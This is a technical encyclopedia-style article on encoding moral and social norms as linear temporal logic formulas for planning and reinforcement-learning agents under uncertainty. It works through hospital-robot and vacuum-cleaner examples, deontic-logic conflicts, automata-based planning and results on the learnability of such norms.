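# Moral and social norms as temporal-logic constraints for agents acting under uncertainty

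## Norms, temporal logic and decisions under uncertainty

A norm is a moral, social or legal rule about what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do. "Do not enter the ward until you have disinfected your hands" is a norm, and so is every article of the traffic code. Since the 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have written such rules as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for specifying how a system should behave over time. They then build agents, mostly simulated robots and game characters, that plan or learn to follow the rules as well as circumstances allow. Agents cannot always follow every rule, because actions do not always have the intended result and norms sometimes conflict. The work therefore combines LTL with the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. It takes its account of duties from deontic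 logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

### What a norm is

A single counterexample makes a general description false, but not a norm. If one nurse walks into the ward with unwashed hands, "nurses always disinfect their hands first" is false, but "nurses ought to disinfect their hands first" still holds, and the nurse has violated it. Nobody can violate a physical constraint, such as a locked door that keeps everyone out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) contrasts obligation with necessity. If p is necessary, then p is true, but "it is obligatory that p" implies nothing about whether p is true. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, accordingly defines a violation as something that is obligatory but not the case.

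The simplest way to impose a norm on an agent is to turn it into a physical constraint by deleting the forbidden actions from the agent's options. This works until every available action breaks some norm, a situation Neufeld calls normative deadlock. The agent then has no actions left to choose from, even though some violations may be far worse than others.

Most norms are conditional. O(a | b) means "a is obligatory when b", so O(lock | night) means that one ought to lock the door at night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, O(not a | b). An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. A strong permission, P(a | b), is an explicit grant that overrides a prohibition. Neufeld's example is the traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. An agent can decline to use a permission but cannot violate it, so a driver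 may still wait at the light.

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because someone has violated another obligation. For example, someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. Any formalism that stops evaluating an agent's conduct after the first violation cannot represent such duties.

Neufeld also includes constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, such as the norm that driving at 65 kph counts as speeding. This norm doesn't forbid anything by itself, but a ban on speeding can't be applied without it.

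A maintenance obligation applies at every moment when its condition holds, like the duty to wear a helmet while cycling. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at some later point, like the duty to go shopping when your spouse asks you to. Achievement obligations often have deadlines, like the duty to return your friend's car by noon.

### Linear temporal logic

LTL extends ordinary propositional logic with operators for time. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence whose entry at each step is the set of facts that hold at that step. The grammar is short:

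φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is an atomic fact such as "injured", ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". X stands for "next" and U for "until". The following clauses fix when a formula holds at step i of a trace:

- p holds at i if p belongs to the set of facts at step i.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both φ and ψ do.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some step k, with k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.

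Two more operators follow from these. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ. G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual definitions. A formula is true of a trace if it holds at step 0.

In one run, a hospital robot uses the dispenser at step 2 and is in the ward from step 3 onwards, so "disinfected" holds only at step 2 and "ward" holds only from step 3. The formula ¬ward U disinfected is true if "disinfected" holds at some step k and "ward" holds at no step before k. Here k can only be 2, and "ward" does not hold at step 0 or 1, so the formula is true. If the robot had also entered the ward at step 1 and left again, the formula would be false, because "ward" would hold before step 2 and there is no other candidate for k.

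In a third trace, the robot stands in the corridor forever, neither disinfecting nor entering the ward. There is no k, so the formula is false even though the robot never entered. This "until" is strong, meaning that its second part has to come true at some point, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. The hospital rule needs the weak version, φ W ψ, which abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ and so is also true if φ holds forever.

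### Five everyday norms as formulas

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never injure anyone | G ¬injured |
| Keep the door locked at night | G (night → locked) |
| Return the car by noon | ¬noon U returned |
| Stay with the child until a parent arrives | with_child W parent |
| Do not enter the ward until you have disinfected your hands | ¬ward W disinfected |

Because of the arrow, the second formula requires nothing during the day, so an open door at lunchtime does not violate it. The shopping duty would be G (asked → F shopping), which means that every request requires a trip to the shops, at that moment or later.

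The deadline needs strong "until", which requires that the car actually come back. The formula is true if the car comes back at some step and noon has not struck at any earlier step. But it does not distinguish a car that comes back at one o'clock from a car that never comes back. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) made a similar objection in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, that deadline formulas built on "until" do not indicate what happens after the deadline.

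With U, but not W, the babysitter would be in breach simply because the parents never came home. The same problem appears in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), which formalizes "don't talk to humans while they are speaking" as a requirement that, at all times, the robot stay silent U the person is not talking. Read strictly, this formula would put the robot in breach if the person talked forever, even if the robot stayed silent. The error is harmless in practice because nobody talks forever, but it makes the robot's compliance depend on what someone else does.

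Rules about the order of events have a second common form. In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013) define "φ before ψ" as ¬(¬φ U ψ), meaning that ψ never happens without an earlier φ. The two forms treat simultaneous events differently. A robot that first disinfects at the same step as it enters the ward satisfies ¬ward W disinfected but violates "disinfected before ward".

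This scheme expresses a permission as an exception to a prohibition, not as a separate formula. The red-light rule, with its exception for safe right turns, becomes G ((red ∧ ¬(turning_right ∧ safe)) → ¬proceed). Whoever writes the formula has to know about the exception in advance.

None of these formulas contains the word "ought". Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge this about theirs, where each norm is implicitly obligatory and the formula describes compliance with it. Neufeld calls a formula a compliance specification if it is true of exactly the traces that keep a norm. A violation specification is true of exactly the traces that break the norm. Logicians dispute whether a formula of this kind expresses an obligation or only describes obedience to it.

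### Violations with and without a date

Some norms can be broken at a definite moment and others cannot. The distinction comes from the study of computer programs, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave it its standard form in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set, so a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation inside the set, so the property can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far.

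A rule of etiquette can be a safety property, since "safety" in this sense doesn't refer to danger. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include first come, first served, which is violated as soon as someone serves a later request before an earlier one. Their examples of liveness include guaranteed service, the property that every request eventually gets an answer.

In the table, the rules about injury, the door, the child and the ward are all safety properties. The shopping duty, G (asked → F shopping), is a liveness property, so a spouse who has put off the shopping for ten years has not yet violated it. Amjad and colleagues study what an observer can conclude from the part of a trace seen so far. A finite observation can establish a violation of G ¬injured but never final compliance, while for "eventually a good state" it can establish compliance but never a violation. It can establish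 neither for the shopping duty, so there is no step at which a monitor could report a breach or a designer could penalize one.

Many properties combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is strong "until". The formula ¬ward U disinfected is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬ward W disinfected, which is a safety property, and F disinfected, which is a liveness property. The deadline formula splits in the same way, but it also fixes when a breach occurs, which is a large part of a deadline's purpose. Since noon is certain to come, a borrower who fails to return the car is in breach at noon and not at some indefinite time.

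Another solution is available for tasks that end, such as a delivery or a game. LTLf has the same grammar as LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces. In De Giacomo and Vardi's version, from *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, F φ requires φ at some step up to and including the last, and G φ requires φ at every step until the end. The shopping duty can therefore be violated on a finite trace, because its formula is false if the trace ends and the spouse has not gone shopping since the latest request.

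Moving from infinite to finite traces can change what a formula means. On infinite traces, G F checked means that the robot checks on the patient infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula is true if and only if "checked" holds at the last step. A robot that neglected the patient all day and checked only at the last step would therefore satisfy the formula.

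"Next" also becomes ambiguous at the end of the trace. Suppose the norm is G (call → X answer) and the patient calls at the very last step. De Giacomo and Vardi's "next" requires a following step, so the robot has violated the norm. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (2026) uses a separate symbol for this strong "next" and reserves the plain X for a weak one, which is true at the last step whatever formula it applies to. Under the weak reading, the robot has complied. Amjad and colleagues caution that LTLf concerns completed traces, which excludes the first hour of a process that will continue. For example, if an inspector stops a robot halfway through an errand, the robot has not failed to run it.

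### Acting when results are uncertain

So far the formulas only evaluate courses of events. To choose between actions, an agent also needs a model of what its actions bring about. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after doing a in state s. A labelled MDP adds a labelling function L, which assigns to each state the atomic facts that hold in it. As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … form a trace, and norms written in LTL are true or false of that trace. Researchers usually take the labelling function as given, as does *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow LTL specifications. For norms this is a substantial assumption, since someone has to decide which states count as "injured".

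A policy is a rule for picking the next action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state; a general policy may use the whole history. What makes one policy better than another is usually a reward, a number R(s, a) that the agent receives for doing a in s. The value of a policy is the expected sum

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can compute a good policy. If it does not, it can learn one by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning.

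Such a model of the hospital robot can have three states: a corridor with no label, a basin labelled "disinfected" and a ward labelled "ward". From the corridor, the robot can enter the ward, which always succeeds, or try to reach the basin, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. From the basin it can only return to the corridor. The robot earns a reward of 10 once, when it enters the ward to deliver medicine, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to the ward is worth 10. Visiting the basin first delays the reward by two steps, which reduces its value to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and occasional failed attempts lower the average to about 8.0. A robot that maximises reward will therefore enter the ward without disinfecting its hands.

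Discounting also affects the obvious remedy, a penalty for breaking the rule. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts only 0.35 times as much as one now, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation gains by postponing it. A more basic problem is that there is nowhere to put the penalty.

### Why the current state is not enough

In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action. When the robot enters the ward from the corridor, the state-action pair is the same whether or not it has disinfected at the basin, so a penalty on that pair punishes a robot that disinfected as much as one that did not. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give another example, in which a robot is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests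 and deliveries, no reward on states and actions can express this. In the 1990s, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that it is often inappropriate to assume that rewards depend only on the current state.

The policy has the same problem as the reward. A stationary policy that always does the same thing in the corridor either enters at once, which breaks the rule, or moves between corridor and basin forever and delivers nothing. Choosing at random helps only partly. If the robot enters on one occasion in ten and otherwise heads for the basin, it breaks the rule with a probability of about 11 per cent. With a policy that has memory, the robot can keep heading for the basin until it has been there and then enter, so it delivers the medicine and never breaks the rule.

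The memory required here is one bit, "has disinfected". Deadlines need more, because judging whether a robot answered a call within five steps requires knowing how long ago the call came, unless the state already contains a clock. Some norms, such as "keep the door locked at night", need no memory because they can be judged one step at a time. For norms that do need memory, an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace as it unfolds, can keep the record. Pairing its states with those of the environment yields an ordinary MDP again, called the product MDP.

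### Executable norms without probabilities

Multi-agent research used LTL norms before probabilities were involved. In a 2013 paper by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a search-and-rescue robot must report a room as surveyed before it goes to another. Different rescue teams may have different rules, so the robot receives the norm as a formula at run time. The method translates the formula into small rules about the current and next steps. It adds an atom, which can be read as "waiting", to serve as the memory bit, and the robot may not leave while this atom is true. The mechanism blocks forbidden actions and inserts required ones. In this model, each action has exactly one result.

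Two years later, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, asked what such a mechanism can guarantee. In their example, the family wants a care robot to leave the room immediately when they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device immediately when asked. If both happen at the same time, a robot that halts is "weakly" compliant because it takes no forbidden step, but it fails both the family and the physician. Strong compliance requires every step of an infinite trace to satisfy the norms. They prove that an agent achieves it exactly when it never reaches a state in which the norms conflict with one another or with what it is able to do. Positive duties can produce such a state, but norms that only forbid actions at the next step cannot, because the robot can always wait. They left to other work the questions of which norm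 to break when a conflict arises and what the agent owes afterwards.

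## Planning to obey one rule with the highest probability

An agent that knows its MDP can compute which policy satisfies an LTL formula with the highest probability. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, worked out how to do this for mobile robots by adapting algorithms from probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that involve chance. Their method translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the MDP, finds the regions in which the robot can keep satisfying the formula forever, and computes the highest probability of reaching one. Kasenberg and Scheutz later built their work on norms on the same method.

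Suppose that the hospital robot must deliver medicine in the ward and disinfect its hands before entering:

F delivered ∧ (¬ward U disinfected)

This time, each attempt to use the dispenser succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it permanently. The MDP has four states. In "corridor" the dispenser still works and in "corridor, broken" it does not; no facts hold in either. In "dispenser" the robot has just cleaned its hands, so "disinfected" holds. In "ward" both "ward" and "delivered" hold, because the robot hands over the medicine as soon as it enters. In either corridor state the robot can wait or enter the ward, and in "corridor" it can also try the dispenser. From "dispenser" it goes back to "corridor", and once in "ward" it stays there.

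### The automaton

A trace never ends, so an automaton that reads it has no last state that could determine whether to accept it. A Rabin automaton accepts or rejects a trace based on which states it visits infinitely often. For F G quiet, "at some point the ward becomes quiet for good", the automaton needs only two states. It is in one after every noisy step and in the other after every quiet step, and the formula is true if it visits the noisy state only finitely often.

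A deterministic Rabin automaton has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀ and a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state for each state and set of facts. It also has a list of pairs (Fin₁, Inf₁), …, (Finₖ, Infₖ), where each Finᵢ and Infᵢ is a set of states. The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits the set Finᵢ only finitely often and the set Infᵢ infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and free software can construct it.

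The hospital formula needs four states. The last three columns give the next state for each set of facts that the automaton can read.

| State | Situation so far | disinfected | ward, delivered | no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | hands not clean, ward not entered | q₁ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁ | hands clean, nothing delivered | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | medicine delivered with clean hands | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |
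| q₃ | ward entered too early | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

The only pair has Fin empty and Inf = {q₂}. An automaton for every conceivable trace would need a fifth state for a robot that delivers the medicine without entering the ward or cleaning its hands, which cannot happen in this hospital. Ding and colleagues advise deleting transitions for sets of facts that never occur in the environment, and then the states that become unreachable.

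### The product MDP

The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Its actions are those of the environment, and its probabilities are

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton does not affect what the robot can do or how likely an action is to work. The robot can reach seven of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs in the hospital. The corridor with a working dispenser now occurs twice, once with q₀ and once with q₁, which supplies the one bit of memory that the ward rule needs.

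### Accepting end components

Over an infinite run, a robot in a finite MDP eventually enters, with probability 1, an end component that it never leaves. An end component is a non-empty set of states with at least one allowed action for each state. The allowed actions never take the robot outside the set, and they let it get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

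An end component is accepting if, for some pair (Fin, Inf), it contains no state whose automaton part is in Fin and at least one whose automaton part is in Inf. A robot that reaches an accepting component and keeps using all the actions allowed there will, with probability 1, visit every state in the component infinitely often and so satisfy the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting maximal end component.

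In the hospital, (ward, q₂) is the only accepting end component. Waiting in the corridor forever is a non-accepting end component.

### The linear program

Let x_p be the highest probability of reaching an accepting component from product state p. It is 1 inside such a component and 0 wherever no policy can reach one. The remaining values are the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

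minimize Σ x_p, subject to 0 ≤ x_p ≤ 1 and x_p ≥ Σ_t P×(p, a, t) x_t for every action a available in p.

The constraints say that a state is worth at least as much as each of its actions. In the hospital they give these values:

| Environment state | Automaton state | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | q₀ | 0.9 |
| dispenser | q₁ | 1 |
| corridor | q₁ | 1 |
| corridor, broken | q₁ | 1 |
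| corridor, broken | q₀ | 0 |
| ward | q₂ | 1 |
| ward | q₃ | 0 |

With clean hands, the robot only has to walk in, so every state with q₁ has value 1. With dirty hands and a broken dispenser, waiting changes nothing and entering leads to q₃, so that state has value 0. For the value x of the starting state, entering gives x ≥ 0, waiting gives x ≥ x, and trying the dispenser gives x ≥ 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The smallest number that meets all three constraints is 0.9. The program minimizes x because larger numbers, such as 1, also meet the constraints, but no policy achieves them.

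To obtain a policy, Ding and colleagues pick in each state an action whose constraint holds with equality. In the hospital example, waiting at the start also meets this condition, since 0.9 = 0.9, but a robot that always waited would succeed with probability 0. Kasenberg and Scheutz prevent this by giving every such action a probability above zero, so that the robot eventually tries the dispenser.

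Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated surveillance robot that picks up a task, goes to one of two regions to observe an event, and must not pick up another task until it has observed the event. This rule, ¬pickup U event, has the same form as the hospital norm. In one of the regions, the robot sees the event on only 80 per cent of its visits. The MDP had 15 states and the automaton had 52, giving 780 product states, and the computation took about 7 seconds on a laptop. The maximum probability was 1, because the robot can return to the region as often as necessary. Ding and colleagues assume that observations on different visits are independent. A dispenser that stays broken violates that assumption, so in the hospital example the breakage has to be part of the state.

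### After the dispenser breaks

If the dispenser is broken and the robot's hands are dirty, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 0 whatever it does. Waiting outside has the same probability as walking in with dirty hands. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that the method then cannot distinguish between policies, since all of them achieve the maximum.

Maximizing the probability of obeying a rule leaves open what the agent does once it can no longer obey it. "Try the dispenser, and stay out if it breaks" and "try the dispenser, and walk in anyway if it breaks" both obey the rule with probability 0.9. Ding and colleagues write that in hopeless states the choice of action is irrelevant and can be arbitrary. This is reasonable for a mission, because a failed mission is over. But a norm still applies to someone who can no longer fully comply with it, and a nurse with dirty hands and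 a broken dispenser ought to stay out of the ward, or at least find another dispenser first.

Scoring the two parts of the formula separately does not settle the matter either. A robot that walks in satisfies F delivered but violates the ward rule, so it scores one. A robot that waits outside forever fails to deliver and also violates ¬ward U disinfected, because the strong "until" requires disinfection to happen eventually, so it scores zero. With the weak "until", waiting would also score one. The choice between U and W does not change the maximum probability of 0.9, because delivery requires entering the ward, but it does affect which failure scores better when the robot cannot satisfy both parts.

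Kasenberg and Scheutz's remedy is to let the robot suspend individual norms in exchange for a penalty. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat the mission as a reward and the norm as a condition that some formula hold with at least a given probability. Their algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the condition. If the hospital robot had to disinfect before entering with a probability of at least 0.85, walking in after a breakage would be admissible, and the reward for delivery would favour it. A threshold of 0.95 would rule that out, but no policy can satisfy a strong "until" with that probability, so the robot would have no admissible policy.

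### The size of the automaton

Translating the formula into an automaton is the slowest step. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, though Ding and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of atomic facts. For n = 3 that is 256 states, and for n = 5 it is more than 4 billion. The other steps are fast by comparison. Finding the end components takes time at most quadratic in the size of the product, and solving the linear program takes polynomial time.

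Automata for everyday norms rarely come near the worst-case size. The automaton for "not this until that" needs only three states: still waiting, released and violated. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which the automata for many formulas were at most exponential in the length of the formula. Even a long formula can have a small automaton. "Stay silent for the next 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms in plain LTL, but its automaton needs only about 100 states.

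Combining many short norms is harder because the automaton must record which of them still bind the robot. Ten independent "until" rules joined by "and" need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states for this. All violations can share one more state, because a conjunction is false as soon as one of its parts is. Sharing that state keeps the automaton small, but it then doesn't record which rules the robot broke or how many.

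### Unknown probabilities

The linear program requires the number 0.9 as an input. A robot that does not know this number has to learn from experience, usually in a simulator, and the designer will want to know how much experience is enough. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the maximum. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

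Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true.

Their counterexample uses two environments that look alike. In a hospital version, a robot with the formula F disinfected stands in front of a dispenser with two unmarked buttons. Each press of the good button releases disinfectant with probability p, and each press of the bad button permanently jams the dispenser with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The good button is on the left in hospital A and on the right in hospital B. A robot that keeps pressing the good button succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and one that keeps pressing the bad button never succeeds.

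As long as no press has had any effect, the learner has the same data in both hospitals. Whatever it does with them, its chance of delivering a near-optimal policy is at most one half in at least one of the two. The probability that N presses all have no effect is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that hospital the learner fails with a probability of at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

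For δ = 0.1 this means 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any N the designer fixes in advance is too small for some p. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on their two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for reliably good policies rose steeply as p fell.

Prohibitions have the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class, because a tiny change in a transition probability can greatly change the probability of satisfying a formula over an infinite run. If an action carries no risk of injury, a robot can repeat it forever and satisfy G ¬injured with probability 1. If each repetition carries a one-in-a-million risk, the robot will eventually injure someone,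 so the probability is 0. No finite sample can rule out a risk that small.

### Formulas and objectives that escape

"Injure nobody in the next thousand steps" and "return the car within 240 steps" are finitary and therefore learnable. "Never injure anyone", "keep the door locked at night" and "stay out of the ward until you have disinfected your hands" are not finitary. Switching to LTLf, which evaluates finite traces, makes F disinfected learnable only if episodes have a fixed maximum length. If an episode can last arbitrarily long, the formula is as hard to learn as before.

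Objectives based on numerical rewards can also be learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two traces with the same first H steps receive scores within ε of each other. An LTL formula gives each trace a score of 0 or 1, so it meets this condition only if it is finitary. Discounted penalties always meet it. With a penalty of 1 per violation and a discount factor of 0.9, all violations after step 66 together change the score by less than 0.01. Many schemes that attach rewards to temporal formulas meet the condition this way, but the guarantee then applies to the discounted score, not the norm. An agent can come within 0.01 of the best score and still violate the norm at every step from the 67th on.

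A designer also cannot simply choose a discount factor close enough to 1, because the right value depends on probabilities that the learner does not know. Suppose that a second dispenser never fails but takes three steps longer to reach. The policy with the highest probability of compliance uses it. A learner that receives a discounted reward of 1 on success compares γ³ for the reliable dispenser with 0.9 for the unreliable one, and goes to the unreliable one unless γ is above 0.965. If the unreliable dispenser worked 99 per cent of the time, γ would have to be above 0.996. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* identifies the same dependence on unknown probabilities in the published translations from LTL to rewards.

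### Guarantees from extra knowledge

Later results recover finite-sample guarantees by assuming some knowledge of the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume a bound on what they call the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run must be to show, with probability 1 − ε, where the agent will end up for good. Given that bound, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

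A designer who knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability can use it to bound the recurrence time, but the bound is loose. For the hospital's seven product states, with a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 420 million steps, whereas every stationary policy on those states settles within 50 steps with probability 0.9.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, attribute the impossibility mainly to the smallest probability being unknown, so they assume a lower bound on it. Their basic case is ¬Avoid U Goal, which has the same form as the hospital norm. They measure regret, which is the gap between the best achievable probability of obeying the rule and the current policy's probability, summed over all training episodes. After K episodes the regret grows only like √K, so the average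 gap shrinks towards zero. Regret is informative for norms because a robot that trains in a real ward commits real violations while it learns.

### Guarantees in the limit

Without extra knowledge, a learner can still converge in the limit. Whether any algorithm does so for all LTL formulas was an open question in 2021. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that one does, and Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues strengthened the result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). At stage k, their algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it uses 1/2ᵏ as both tolerance and failure probability. Eventually the guess is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns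 only optimal policies.

In the hospital, where the smallest probability is 0.1, the guess is correct from stage 4 on. The chance that any later stage produces a suboptimal policy is at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. But a designer who does not know the probabilities cannot tell that the guess is correct from stage 4, and so cannot use the result to decide when to stop training and certify the robot.

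In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) regard a guarantee in the limit as close to the best possible, and they obtain one with a much simpler learner. The learner keeps a single estimate of the probability of success for each state-action pair, and after each step it moves that estimate towards the best estimate in the next state. It uses no discount factor and does not estimate transition probabilities. The proof requires that the MDP have no end components apart from its final states.

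The hospital robot violates that condition because it can wait in the corridor. Suppose several lucky tries push the estimate for trying the dispenser up to 0.95, and the robot then waits for a step. The estimate for waiting also rises towards 0.95. Further tries bring the estimate for trying down to 0.9, but nothing lowers the estimate for waiting, because waiting leads back to the same state, where the estimate for waiting is now the highest. The robot would then prefer to wait forever. Chang and Bansal note that a standard construction removes such loops by merging each end component into a single state, but applying it requires knowing where the loops are.

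## A cleaning robot with four conflicting norms

When Kasenberg and Scheutz published their planner in 2018, they knew of no other work that used LTL directly to represent moral and social norms in MDPs. They tried it on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a human. The robot should keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, protect the human from injury and not interrupt them, but it often cannot do all four at once. The planner lets the robot suspend a norm for a step in exchange for a penalty, and it searches for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

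### Why conflicts need special treatment

Suppose there is broken glass on the floor. The robot ought to vacuum it up because the room should be clean, but ought not to because glass damages the robot. In standard deontic logic, this conflict makes everything obligatory. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, trace this to three principles that each look harmless. By aggregation, if A and B are both obligatory, then "A and B" is obligatory, so the robot ought to vacuum and not vacuum. A contradiction implies every statement, including "the robot breaks a window". By inheritance, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the robot ought to break a window. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this normative explosion.

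Giving up any of the three principles stops the explosion, but it also blocks reasonable inferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has promised Jones a meeting and promised Smith not to meet Jones. They also ought to visit Tom and, if they do, to give him a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, yet it no longer follows that they ought to deliver it. Strasser and colleagues avoid most of this loss with logics that restrict inheritance only where obligations conflict. But logic alone does not settle what to do. They mention a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who felt obliged both to join the fight against Nazi Germany and to stay with his ill mother. For such a pair, their logic can establish that he ought to do one or the other, but not which.

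Sometimes it is obvious which of two conflicting obligations takes priority. Someone with a lunch appointment and a choking child ought to take the child to hospital. But the Encyclopedia notes that standard deontic logic has no way to let one obligation override another.

Planning for the highest probability of compliance does not help either, since it ranks all policies equally when none can keep every norm. The vacuum cleaner cannot fully comply even with the cleaning norm alone, because the human keeps making messes.

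Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid both problems by drawing no inferences from the norms. They compute the best the agent can do in its environment, and the MDP determines which norms conflict. For example, cleaning conflicts with self-protection when there is glass on the floor, but not when there is only dust. Most conflict-tolerant logics, as the Encyclopedia points out, concentrate on obligations that contradict each other logically, although conflicts often arise from circumstances.

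### The rooms and the norms

The human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and makes a mess with a probability that is usually 0.2. Removing one unit of dirt takes one step of vacuuming and two units of battery. The robot can recharge at a dock but cannot vacuum while docked. It has ten units of health, which it cannot replenish.

The norms are as follows, where ∀x means "for every x":

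| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not be damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | ∀x. G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | ∀h. G (human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |

Kasenberg and Scheutz classify these norms as a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm. The classification does not affect the calculation, where a moral norm differs from a social one only in its formula and weight. One step with an injured human carries the same penalty as 200 steps with damage to the robot, or 40,000 steps with a dirty floor.

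### Suspending a norm

Each norm has its own automaton. At every step, the robot picks an ordinary action and chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the facts of the next state. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

The automaton for G roomsClean has two states, "clean so far" and "violated", and no way back from "violated". A robot that suspends the norm whenever the floor is dirty remains in "clean so far", so the norm applies again as soon as the suspension ends. The violation cost of an infinite run is

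Viol = Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t),

with γ = 0.99 in all the experiments. Suspending the cleaning norm forever therefore costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, restates the idea without automata. The cost of a trace for one norm is the discounted size of the smallest set of steps one would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the norm. If the floor was dirty at three steps, one has to delete those three.

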